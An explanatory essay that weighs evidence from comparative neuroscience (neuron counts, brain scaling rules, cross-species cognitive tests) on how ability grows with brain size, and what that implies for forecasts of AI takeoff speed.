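# What comparative neuroscience suggests about returns to cognitive scale

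## The question, and what "returns to cognitive scale" means

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans have gone to the Moon. But elephants and whales have bigger brains than humans do.

Comparative neuroscience studies how brains differ between species and how those differences relate to what animals can do. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in it because brains, like AI models, vary widely in size. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, credits the Moon landing to the three-pound human brain and suggests that a better mind could do a great deal. *Evolution of Consciousness* also mentions the Moon landing, and notes that humans have neither the largest brain nor the most folded one. Both observations are correct, but neither shows what happens when a brain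 grows and nothing else about it changes.

Cognitive scale is the amount of computing material in a mind, such as the number of neurons in a brain, or the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of computation in an AI model. Returns to cognitive scale, the quantity in dispute, are the gains in ability, or in the benefit from ability, that come from increasing scale while keeping the design the same.

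### Takeoff speed

Forecasters care about these returns because of an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to his 2014 book.

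Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* says both ends of that interval are hard to pin down and proposes tracking the pace of physical technology instead, in fields such as batteries and robotics. A study from the funder Open Philanthropy starts the interval earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends it at 100%. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, some critics would measure the work needed to make the systems safe instead of clock time.

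On any of these definitions, large returns to scale favour a fast takeoff, because an AI that helped to enlarge its successor would make that successor much more capable of enlarging the next one. If returns shrink quickly, each round adds less than the one before, and progress slows unless better designs or much more hardware compensate.

### Neurons, synapses and cortex

A neuron is a nerve cell that fires brief electrical pulses along a thin fibre. At the end of the fibre, it usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The junction between the two cells is a synapse, and much of learning consists of synapses growing stronger or weaker. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The human brain has very roughly a hundred trillion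 synapses.

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain. It handles much of perception, planning and, in humans, language. Birds have no layered cortex like that of mammals, but a region called the pallium performs comparable functions. Brain size and the number of neurons in the cortex are different measures of scale, so they can rank the same animals differently.

### Four links

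The argument from brains to takeoff speed has four parts. Scale has to produce ability. Scale also requires energy and much else. Ability has to produce outcomes that matter, such as surviving offspring for an animal or useful discoveries for a researcher. And those outcomes have to help further improve the mind that produced them.

The middle of this chain is easiest to see in an animal. Biologists measure the benefit of an organ by its marginal fitness return, the extra reproductive success that one more unit of investment brings. For a brain,

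net gain from one more neuron = (ability added per neuron × offspring gained per unit of ability) − offspring lost to the neuron's cost.

Natural selection tends to enlarge a brain while this sum is positive and to stop when it reaches zero. A species can therefore stop at a small brain for different reasons. Extra neurons might add little ability, the added ability might not help the animal to breed, or the energy might do more good in the immune system. Brain size alone does not show which of these reasons applies. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the fullest attempt to draw this evidence together for AI, separates the cognitive return on brain size from the fitness return on cognition. Yudkowsky's example is John von Neumann, one of the ablest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had only one child.

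The fourth link is the most important one for AI, but it has no close parallel in biology, because no animal has been able to use its intelligence to give itself a larger brain. The process grows if each unit of improvement leads to more than one further unit, and dies away if it leads to less than one. Yudkowsky compares it to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Sustained growth rests on the assumption that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis.

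Writers often present evidence on one link as evidence on another. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks a "law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells is very likely, and the first burden the article lists is energy: the brain is 2% of a person's weight but burns 20% of the calories the body uses at rest. That is a reason for brains to stay small, but it doesn't show that the next billion neurons would add less ability than the last billion. The online discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy* also mixes up the links. One participant reasons that evolution would have raised human intelligence until the returns diminished. The reply lists the width of the birth canal, limits on calories and trade-offs with other organs, which are all constraints on brain size. It adds that intelligence that helps a group may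 not benefit the individual, which concerns the link from ability to outcomes. The Moon landing is no better as evidence on returns to scale, because citing it connects brain size directly to an outcome.

### Kinds of returns

"Diminishing returns" covers several patterns with very different consequences. In the table, a mind with one unit of scale always has an ability of 10. The numbers are invented.

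| Kind of return | Rule (*s* = scale) | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than proportional | 10 × *s*² | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Proportional | 10 × *s* | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Less than proportional | 10 × √*s* | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| Logarithmic | 10 + 5 for each doubling | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Saturating | 20 − 10/*s* | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |

The first three rows are power laws, y = a·x^b, and differ only in the scaling exponent b. Doubling the scale more than doubles the ability when b is above one, and less than doubles it when b is below one. Logarithmic returns add the same amount at every doubling, so each added unit brings less than the one before. In the table, the second unit adds 5, while the fifth to eighth units together add 5. Logarithmic growth is slow but has no ceiling, whereas saturating growth cannot exceed a fixed limit, which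 is 20 here.

The lower rows are hard to tell apart over a short range. At eight units the square root gives 28 and the logarithm 25, a difference too small to detect with any realistic error in measuring ability. At 1,024 units they give 320 and 60. The step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's is at most two doublings, so a curve that fits it well may still be badly wrong for an AI system hundreds of times larger than its predecessor.

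With logarithmic returns, the speed of progress also depends on how fast scale grows. If scale doubles every year, ability rises by a steady amount each year. Chess programs behaved roughly like this. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power brought a steady rise in how many moves ahead a fixed program could search, and apparently in its rating too. Other cases on his list follow different curves. For example, the later stages of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He concludes that there is no single law of cognitive returns, and that each case describes a different kind of investment. That seems right, and it is a reason not to pick one curve from history and extend it to AI.

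### The yardstick problem

All of the patterns in the table require ability to be measured in units, as length and weight are. Intelligence has no natural unit, and IQ scores do not provide one.

The reason is how test makers produce the scores. They give the test to a large, representative sample of people, which OpenStax's *Measures of intelligence* calls norming. They then convert the raw results so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) of 15 points. A score of 130 places someone in about the top 2% of the population, but that person is not 30% smarter than someone who scores 100, as Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not the same as a rise from 133 to 136.

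Psychologists disagree about how serious this is. Haier describes IQ as an interval scale, where equal gaps should mean equal differences in intelligence, but adds that the scores only estimate a person's rank. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that the scores are ordinal at best, meaning they only put people in order. The standard example of an ordinal scale is Mohs hardness, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. The step from 9 to 10 need not be the same amount of hardness as the step from 1 to 2. On either view, IQ is not a ratio scale, which would have a true zero, so the scores can't show that one person is twice as intelligent as another.

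Chess shows how the choice of measure affects a claim about returns. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Suppose a program gains 120 points each time its computing power doubles, and starts level with a fixed opponent. After one, two and three doublings it leads by 120, 240 and 360 points, so its returns measured in rating are logarithmic. If we ignore draws, its chance of winning starts at 50% and rises to about 67%, 80% and 89%. By that measure the returns are saturating, with a ceiling at 100%. Expressed as odds, the same chances are about 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, which rise in proportion to computing power.

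So anyone who reports diminishing returns has to name the measure. Chalmers's thesis also lacks a unit, and without one an "equal increase" in intelligence means nothing. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that no general measure covers all possible minds and uses a rough intuitive spectrum instead. Haier hopes for physical measures such as reaction time in milliseconds, which do have a true zero, but reaction time may not be what AI forecasters want to know about.

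Some findings do not depend on how ability is measured. These include whether more scale helps at all and the rate at which one input substitutes for another. For example, if a better design at one unit of scale performs as well as the old design at four, the two will have equal ratings, win rates and odds. Outcomes such as offspring or income have their own units, but they measure the benefits of ability rather than ability itself.

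### Size, design, speed and number

A mind can improve by growing, getting a better design, running faster, or working alongside more minds like itself. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Design can matter much more than size. Yudkowsky compares the chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the later Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and used 11.8 billion operations per second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain's design also leaves enormous room for improvement, given how poorly most people multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues instead that a sudden, very large gain from better software is unlikely, because evolution has searched the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly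 found similar solutions. Data on brain size cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about design.

Speed matters most when each step of thought depends on the one before. Neurons fire roughly 2 to 200 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in half a second has used at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many cells took part in each. Computers can run far more steps in that time. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, though it would still have to wait for its experiments. Yudkowsky gives the example of astronomers, who would still be limited mostly by telescope time if they thought twice as fast.

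As for number, in 1999 Kasparov played one game of chess over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but lost after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the team had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov. Most of the voters were too weak to contribute much, so the game is a poor guide to what thousands of Kasparovs could have done. Copies of a capable AI would be closer to that case.

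Comparisons between species seldom separate the effects of brain size from those of brain design, because species that differ in brain size also differ in how their brains are organised. Human brains are far more alike, which makes comparisons among people cleaner, but AI Impacts cautions that some of the variation among people may come from harmful mutations. The effects of such mutations would reveal very little about the benefits of a larger brain, just as breaking a random part of a machine reveals very little about what adding a part would do.

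## What to count: brain mass, relative size and neurons

Brain mass is the oldest measure of cognitive scale and the easiest to obtain. Mammal brains vary in mass by a factor of about 100,000, and the species with the largest brains, such as whales and primates, behave more flexibly than those with the smallest. But mass is a poor guide to flexibility when the animals have different ancestry. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 g (chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, 2013). The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a larger brain than the capuchin monkey (75 g against 52 g), but the monkey has a much richer repertoire of behaviour.

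### Relative size

A large animal has more muscle to move and more skin to feel with, so perhaps only the brain tissue not needed for those jobs is available for thinking. The encephalisation quotient (EQ) is meant to account for this by dividing an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. The psychologist Harry Jerison, who developed it, took the expected mass to be 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3.5 kg and an actual brain mass of around 4.6 kg, so its EQ is 1.3. Humans have an EQ between 7 and 8, higher than any other mammal.

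EQ appeals mostly because it ranks humans first, but Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, finds serious faults in it. Capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. EQ is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much brain mass an animal has beyond what's expected. If two animals both have an EQ of 2, and their expected brain masses are 5 g and 500 g, the first has 5 g more than expected and the second has 500 g more.

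EQ also depends on which species are used for comparison. The human EQ drops to just over 3 when humans are compared with monkeys and apes instead of all mammals. The human brain was within 10% of the size expected from a sample of primates that excluded the great apes. Herculano-Houzel suggests that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, rather than humans having unusually large brains. The elephant's EQ varies too. *Aging*, a review of what we can learn about growing old from elephants, puts it at 2.0.

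### Counting neurons

If neurons do the computing, the natural alternative is to count them. The traditional method is stereology. Researchers slice the tissue, count the cells inside small sampling frames under a microscope, and multiply the density by the volume of the region. This works well with enough samples, but too few can give a poor estimate because neurons are much denser in some places than in others.

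In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published the isotropic fractionator, a method that removes the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on half a whale brain. They cut the cortex into 148 blocks and ground each one in a glass tube with detergent, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The team dyed the nuclei, shook the liquid until it was uniform, counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and scaled up to the full volume. They then used an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, to find what share of the cells were neurons.

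Suppose 100 nanolitres of the liquid contain 150 nuclei. Forty millilitres then contain 60 million. If a fifth of them carry NeuN, the block had 12 million neurons.

The method's counts agree with those from stereology when stereologists sample enough tissue. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, treats the method as validated. The method also helped overturn a textbook claim that glia, the brain's supporting cells, outnumber neurons ten to one. The ratio of glia to neurons in the human brain is below one to one.

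The fractionator destroys the tissue, along with any record of how the cells connected. Not every type of neuron carries NeuN, so the antibody can miss some. Because each brain takes so much work, sample sizes are tiny.

*Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows how much this last problem affects the best-known result, that a human brain has 86 billion neurons. That figure is the average of four men, whose counts ran from 79 to 95 billion. With only four brains, the average for men could plausibly lie anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds no satisfactory explanation for the gap. Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses the difficulty of working with human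 brains after death, but also recommends using such numbers cautiously.

This uncertainty affects any calculation of returns to scale. If a chimpanzee has exactly 28 billion neurons, a human has between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many, which is between 1.1 and 1.8 doublings. That range alone could make an estimate of the ability gained per doubling wrong by more than half.

### Scaling rules

The number of neurons in a gram of brain varies between groups of mammals. Within a group, brain mass follows a power law in the number of neurons, with an exponent that Herculano-Houzel and her co-workers put at roughly 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore makes a rodent brain about 40 times as heavy (10^1.6), but a primate brain only about 13 times as heavy (10^1.1). Her 2009 review uses slightly lower exponents, 1.55 and 1.056, which give increases of about 35 and 11 times.

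The difference comes from cell size. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger ones, counting all their branches, whereas primate neurons stay about the same size as their number increases. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in brain mass corresponds to about four times as many neurons in rodents and eight times as many in primates.

This explains the puzzle of the capybara. Its brain is heavier than a capuchin's but has only 1.6 billion neurons, 0.3 billion of them in the cortex, while the capuchin's has 3.7 billion, with 1.1 billion in the cortex. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human's, about 1.5 kg, would have only 12 billion neurons. One with the human count of 86 billion would weigh 35 kg, about four times as much as the largest brain of any living animal.

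These rules are averages over the species measured so far, and they shift as the sample grows. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use an exponent of 1.29 for all non-primates together and 1.13 for primates, so a brain with ten times the neurons has about 20 times the mass in non-primates and 13 times in primates. For the cortex alone, the figures are about 38 and 12 times. Some species deviate widely from the rules. Raccoons have twice as many cortical neurons as predicted, and the one brown bear examined had a quarter of the predicted number.

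In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, sees evidence that primates and birds gained an advantage in "hardware" rather than "software". Denser packing fits more neurons into the same brain mass, but it doesn't show how much ability each added neuron brings. Shulman notes that signals have less distance to cover in a compact brain. A primate may therefore think faster than an elephant with the same number of neurons, in which case a comparison between them would reflect speed as well as scale.

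### The measures compared

The table compares the measures. The elephant's neuron counts come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The higher figure for the pilot whale comes from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014). Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report the other whale counts and the chimpanzee's cortical count. The minke whale's EQ follows from Jerison's formula.

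| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | All neurons | Cortical neurons | Synapses, if equally dense (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7–8 | 86 billion | 16 billion | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 2–3 | 28 billion | 6–7 billion | 0.3 |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3–2.0 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 3 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 2.4 | – | 37 billion (stereology) or about 3 billion (predicted) | 2.4 |
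| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 0.6 | 57 billion | 12.8 billion (stereology) or 3.2 billion (fractionator) | 1.8 |
| Macaw | about 0.02 kg | – | – | about 2 billion, like a macaque monkey | – |

Humans rank first on EQ. The elephant ranks first on brain mass and total neurons, while the ranking on cortical neurons depends on which whale count is right. Brain mass can be a poor guide to neuron count. A macaque's brain is more than four times as heavy as a macaw's but has roughly the same number of cortical neurons.

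The synapse figures in the last column are the least certain. Synapses are the nearest counterpart to the parameters of an AI model, but nobody has counted them across whole brains of these species. The few available studies suggest that a cubic millimetre of brain holds about the same number in different animals, according to the chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*. If so, total synapses are proportional to brain mass, and the elephant has three times as many as a human. Estimates for humans are also indirect. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron and halves the result, so any error in the neuron count causes a proportional error in the synapse estimate.

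### Why the elephant is a weak counterexample

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but this is weaker evidence against large returns to scale than it seems, because 251 billion of its 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons.

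Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The elephant has fewer cortical neurons than a human, so if those are the neurons that matter for thinking, the elephant is not evidence that adding more would bring little benefit.

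Before this count, the same researchers had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracks cognitive ability best, and the cerebellum does contribute to thinking. By that measure, the elephant ranks above humans, with three times as many neurons. Narrowing the measure to the cortex is reasonable given the anatomy, but the researchers did so after seeing the result, so the elephant doesn't count as a successful test of the narrower measure. The count also comes from only one elephant, an adult male.

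### Whales and dolphins

Whales are a more serious problem, because some studies have found large numbers of neurons in the cortex itself. Mortensen and colleagues examined ten pilot whales (a large species of dolphin) from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons (range 29 to 46 billion), almost twice the human figure from the same method. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, calculated an even higher total for the killer whale. If these estimates are right, either the number of cortical neurons does not explain what sets humans apart, or whales are far more capable than anyone has shown.

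The 2025 minke whale study casts doubt on them. An earlier team had used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in that species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule predicts for a cortex of that mass. They use the rule for hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales, to predict about 3 billion for a pilot whale and 4.7 billion for a killer whale. Their figures for all three species are lower than the chimpanzee's.

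They attribute the higher counts to undersampling. The earlier minke whale team sampled 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per animal, so each counted neuron represents nearly 190 million in their final estimate.

That explanation seems incomplete. Counting 200 randomly sampled cells gives a random error of about 7%, or more if the tissue is uneven, but random errors should make some counts too low and others too high. A fourfold excess points to a systematic error in one of the methods. An obvious candidate for the killer whale is that Ridgway and colleagues measured density at four sites and averaged the layers of the cortex as if they were equally thick. The outermost layer is unusually thick in whales and had about 500 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with 37,000 in the next layer, so equal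 weighting made their average too high.

The fractionator could also be wrong. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that it isn't, partly because their count of 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex fits the earlier stereological estimate of glia. But if the NeuN antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, enough to explain the whole disagreement, the method would have counted them as non-neuronal cells. They would make up only 7% of that count, too few for this check to reveal. Fin whale counts from the 1950s add to the doubt. They found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of cortical grey matter (the tissue that holds most of the cell bodies), which is between the new minke figure of about 2,400 and the 11,000 or so implied by the older minke estimate.

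The low numbers are still more likely because the minke whale fits the pattern of other mammals so well. But they come from one animal, a baleen whale, and are only predictions for pilot whales and killer whales, the species that matter most here. A fractionator count of a pilot whale's neurons would do more to settle the question than further argument about sampling.

Even an exact count would not show whether a whale's neurons do as much as a primate's. Minke whale neurons have shorter branches and fewer connection points than those of the giraffe, a relative with a much smaller brain. They also all contain a protein linked to heat production and, according to one hypothesis, whales evolved large brains partly to keep the brain warm in cold water.

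Neuron counts also depend on body size. Herculano-Houzel inferred that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had the mental abilities of a monkey from estimates of its neuron count. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reply in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so intelligence isn't needed to explain a high count in a huge animal. In the non-primate data of Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a tenfold heavier body comes with nearly three times as many cortical neurons. Counting neurons avoids the arbitrary formula behind EQ, but researchers still have to account for body size.

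### A scaled-up primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel's best-known claim is that the human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Her rule predicts that a 1.5 kg primate brain should have 93 billion neurons, close to the human average of 86 billion. On this view, humans follow the same rule as monkeys but have the largest brain of any primate.

The rule fits less well for the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most to her argument. It predicts 25 billion cortical neurons, but humans have about 16 billion, over a third fewer. The human figure is also uncertain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

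"Linearly" describes how brain mass relates to the number of neurons, not how ability relates to either. Herculano-Houzel expects ability to rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combinations, and thinks there may be thresholds. If so, returns to scale would be very large, but this is a conjecture, and cell counts provide no evidence for it.

Cell counts also can't show whether the brain's design stayed the same as it grew. If evolution also improved the design, crediting the whole cognitive difference between humans and chimpanzees to size would overstate the returns to scale. Genetic evidence suggests that both size and design changed. Several genes found only in the human lineage arose as partial copies of older genes. Two of them, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, increase the supply of the fetal cells that produce cortical neurons, so they affect scale. Another,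 SRGAP2C, makes synapses mature more slowly and lets each neuron form more of them, which is closer to a change in design.

Other changes lie outside the genes. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that have changed about ten times faster than expected since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Gadye's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* describes a 2025 experiment on them at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers grew neurons from human and chimpanzee cell lines. The human cells grew several neurites, the projections that send and receive signals, while the chimpanzee cells mostly grew one. When the researchers inserted the human versions into chimpanzee cells, those cells also grew more neurites. This is direct evidence that human neurons differ in more than number, but it comes from cells in a dish, and nobody knows how much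 the extra neurites contribute to a person's ability.

Some features once thought to distinguish the human brain turned out not to. Von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells once thought special to humans and other great apes, also occur in whales and elephants. The human cortex holds only 19% of the brain's neurons, much as in other mammals, although it makes up 82% of the brain's mass. According to Herculano-Houzel, modern measurements have overturned the view that humans have a disproportionately large prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning, although one part of it, area 10, may be relatively enlarged. Researchers have also reported extra wiring beneath the human prefrontal cortex, and Ridgway and colleagues suggest that this may give humans an advantage over whales in processing information.

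## Do species with bigger brains think better?

Researchers give the same test to many species and check whether those with bigger brains score higher, because a neuron count alone doesn't show what the neurons do for the animal. Among primates, the species with bigger brains usually do score higher. The evidence from other animals is patchier, and very little of it bears on how the returns change as brains get bigger.

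### Pooled experiments on primates

Most early experiments compared only a few species at a time. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled these experiments to ask whether some primates do better on many kinds of tasks. They found 30 usable procedures of nine kinds, covering 24 genera (a genus is a group of closely related species). In one procedure, the animal had to slide food off a bent wire, sometimes by pushing the food away first. In another kind of problem, several strings crossed and only one led to food. The researchers ranked the genera within each procedure, then used a statistical model to look for a common ability that could explain the ranks.

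Genera differed in overall performance, and the great apes outperformed the other lineages. No genus did especially well at just one kind of problem, as it would if its brain had evolved for a particular skill.

In 2007 Deaner and a partly different team asked which of eight brain measures best predicts this overall ability. Whole-brain size and the size of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cortex, both predicted it well. Measures that corrected for body size did not, according to *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's announcement of the result. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) reports that absolute brain size also predicts ability better than relative size in later primate studies. Deaner still thought that some correction for body size was probably necessary, partly because elephants and whales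 would otherwise rank as smarter than people.

These data are ranks, so they can't show the shape of the curve relating brain size to ability. A genus comes first whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin. Any distances between genera on the final scale come from the statistical model, so a tenfold larger brain predicts a higher rank but not a fixed amount of extra ability. The samples were also small. On one set of bent-wire problems, researchers compared seven chimpanzees and bonobos with 16 macaques. Another set included only two guenons (African monkeys) and four capuchins, and the researchers dropped its squirrel monkeys because most of them never tried.

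It is also uncertain whether brain size is what matters. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013) argues that body size seems to predict Deaner's scores better than brain size does, and that the underlying data are neither accurate nor comprehensive. The two explanations are hard to separate because body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates (*Whatever you want*, 2019). Revising a few measurements could therefore change which one predicts the scores better.

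### Self-control in 36 species

Pooling old experiments means combining different procedures. Evan MacLean and many co-authors avoided this in 2014 by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) describes both tasks. In the A-not-B task, the animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the cylinder task, the animal learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

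Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, while social group size was a poor one. But much of the brain-volume result comes from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) points out that MacLean's team found a significant correlation with brain size only in anthropoids, the group that contains monkeys, apes and humans (p < 0.01), and not in other mammals (p = 0.71). On the A-not-B task, in which animals choose among three cups, only the anthropoids scored reliably above chance (one in three).

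A bigger brain may do nothing for self-control outside the anthropoids, or the task may have been too hard or too strange for the other animals. If every species was guessing, their scores would not reflect any difference in ability. The comparison with chance included only six species of lemurs and their relatives and three species of birds, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Researchers also disagree about what the tasks measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the dataset's size is welcome but that the data give no insight into how self-control evolved. In everyday use, self-control means giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later, and holding back a reach is much simpler than that.

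### Puzzle boxes for carnivores

Carnivores provide a check on the primate results because they vary widely in brain size, body size and social life. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers gave steel-mesh boxes to 140 animals of 39 species at nine North American zoos. Each box held the animal's favourite food behind a door with a sliding bolt. The animals had fasted for 24 hours and had half an hour to open the box. Animals from species under 22 kg received a half-sized box.

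Forty-nine animals succeeded, including nine of the 13 bears and seven of the 13 members of the raccoon family. None of the five mongooses did. Species with large brains for their body size did better. Absolute brain size had no significant effect on its own, the reverse of the result in primates. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025) cites this experiment when reviewing the idea that brain size predicts cognition, which it still describes as highly controversial.

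The experiment supports a positive effect of relative brain size but gives almost no idea of its strength, and the fitted estimate is hard to take literally. For a fixed body mass, the model implies that doubling the brain multiplies an animal's odds of opening the box by about 360, and that a tenfold larger brain multiplies them by about 300 million. At the low end of the model's 95% range, these multipliers are 2.5 and 20. The tenfold figures also go well beyond the data, because relative brain size varied only about fivefold among the carnivores in the study. If the model leaves out body mass, a tenfold larger brain multiplies the odds by about 25, with a range from 0.25 to 2,500.

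Relative brain size also has problems. A species can end up with a large brain for its body because its body has shrunk. *Why big brains?* reports evidence that brain size in carnivores lags behind body size over evolutionary time, so a species' relative brain size may partly reflect how its body changed recently. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to correct for body size.

### A memory test with 41 primates

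ManyPrimates, a collaboration that runs the same experiment at many sites, tested short-term memory in 421 animals from 41 primate species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. The collaboration compared the scores with 11 features of each species' life, including diet, group size and home range, and found no link with any of them.

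*Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that larger-brained species chose correctly more often. Predicted accuracy rises by about 8 percentage points with each doubling of brain mass, so a tenfold larger brain predicts about 26 more correct choices per hundred (uncertainty range 5 to 34). Encephalization quotient (EQ) was not a useful predictor.

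With all 41 species, the result just missed significance once corrected for multiple tests. But many species had only one or two animals. When van Schaik and colleagues removed the thinly sampled species step by step, the fit improved each time. It was nearly perfect for the last 11 species, which all had at least ten animals. Discarding 30 of 41 species is a reason for some suspicion, but the estimated gain for a tenfold larger brain stayed at 26 points while its range narrowed to between 17 and 35, as we would expect if the discarded species were mostly adding noise.

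Larger-brained species may not owe their higher scores to better memory. They were already ahead at a delay of zero seconds, and as the delay grew they lost accuracy at about the same rate as other species. If memory explained their lead, it should have widened with the delay. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that the test partly measures how well animals direct their attention. They cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys did much better with nine boxes to choose from than with two, apparently because they didn't bother to watch closely when the task was easy.

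### The shape of the curve

van Schaik and colleagues entered brain mass as a logarithm. So did the carnivore researchers and MacLean's team. This is standard practice because brain sizes span such a wide range, and it makes the statistics better behaved. It isn't a finding about returns. Any curve that rises with brain size also rises with its logarithm, so a significant slope doesn't show that returns are logarithmic.

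The candidate curves differ little on the memory test. The second column of the table gives values from the line that van Schaik and colleagues fitted to their 11 best-sampled species. The third gives values from a power law, with an exponent of 0.195, chosen to match that line at 10 g and 400 g.

| Brain mass | Correct choices, logarithmic | Correct choices, power law | Odds of a correct choice, from the logarithmic line |
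|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 40% | 40% | 0.7 to 1 |
| 63 g | 61% | 57% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 400 g | 82% | 82% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 1,500 g | 97% | 106% | 33 to 1 |

Between 10 g and 400 g, roughly from a small monkey's brain to a great ape's, the two curves differ by at most about four points. Telling them apart would take precise scores for several species with mid-sized brains. Van Schaik and colleagues fitted only the logarithm. The researchers who studied carnivores tested for a curved effect of group size, but not of brain size.

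The curves do separate at 1,500 g, about the mass of a human brain, but the test has a ceiling effect there. The power law predicts an impossible score, and the logarithmic curve predicts almost 100%. An animal with a brain much larger than a human's couldn't score noticeably higher than a human on this task, however capable it was.

Scores also have a floor. At 2 g, roughly the size of a mouse lemur's brain, the logarithmic line predicts 22% correct, which is worse than guessing. The true curve has to flatten at both ends because of the scoring rather than anything about brains.

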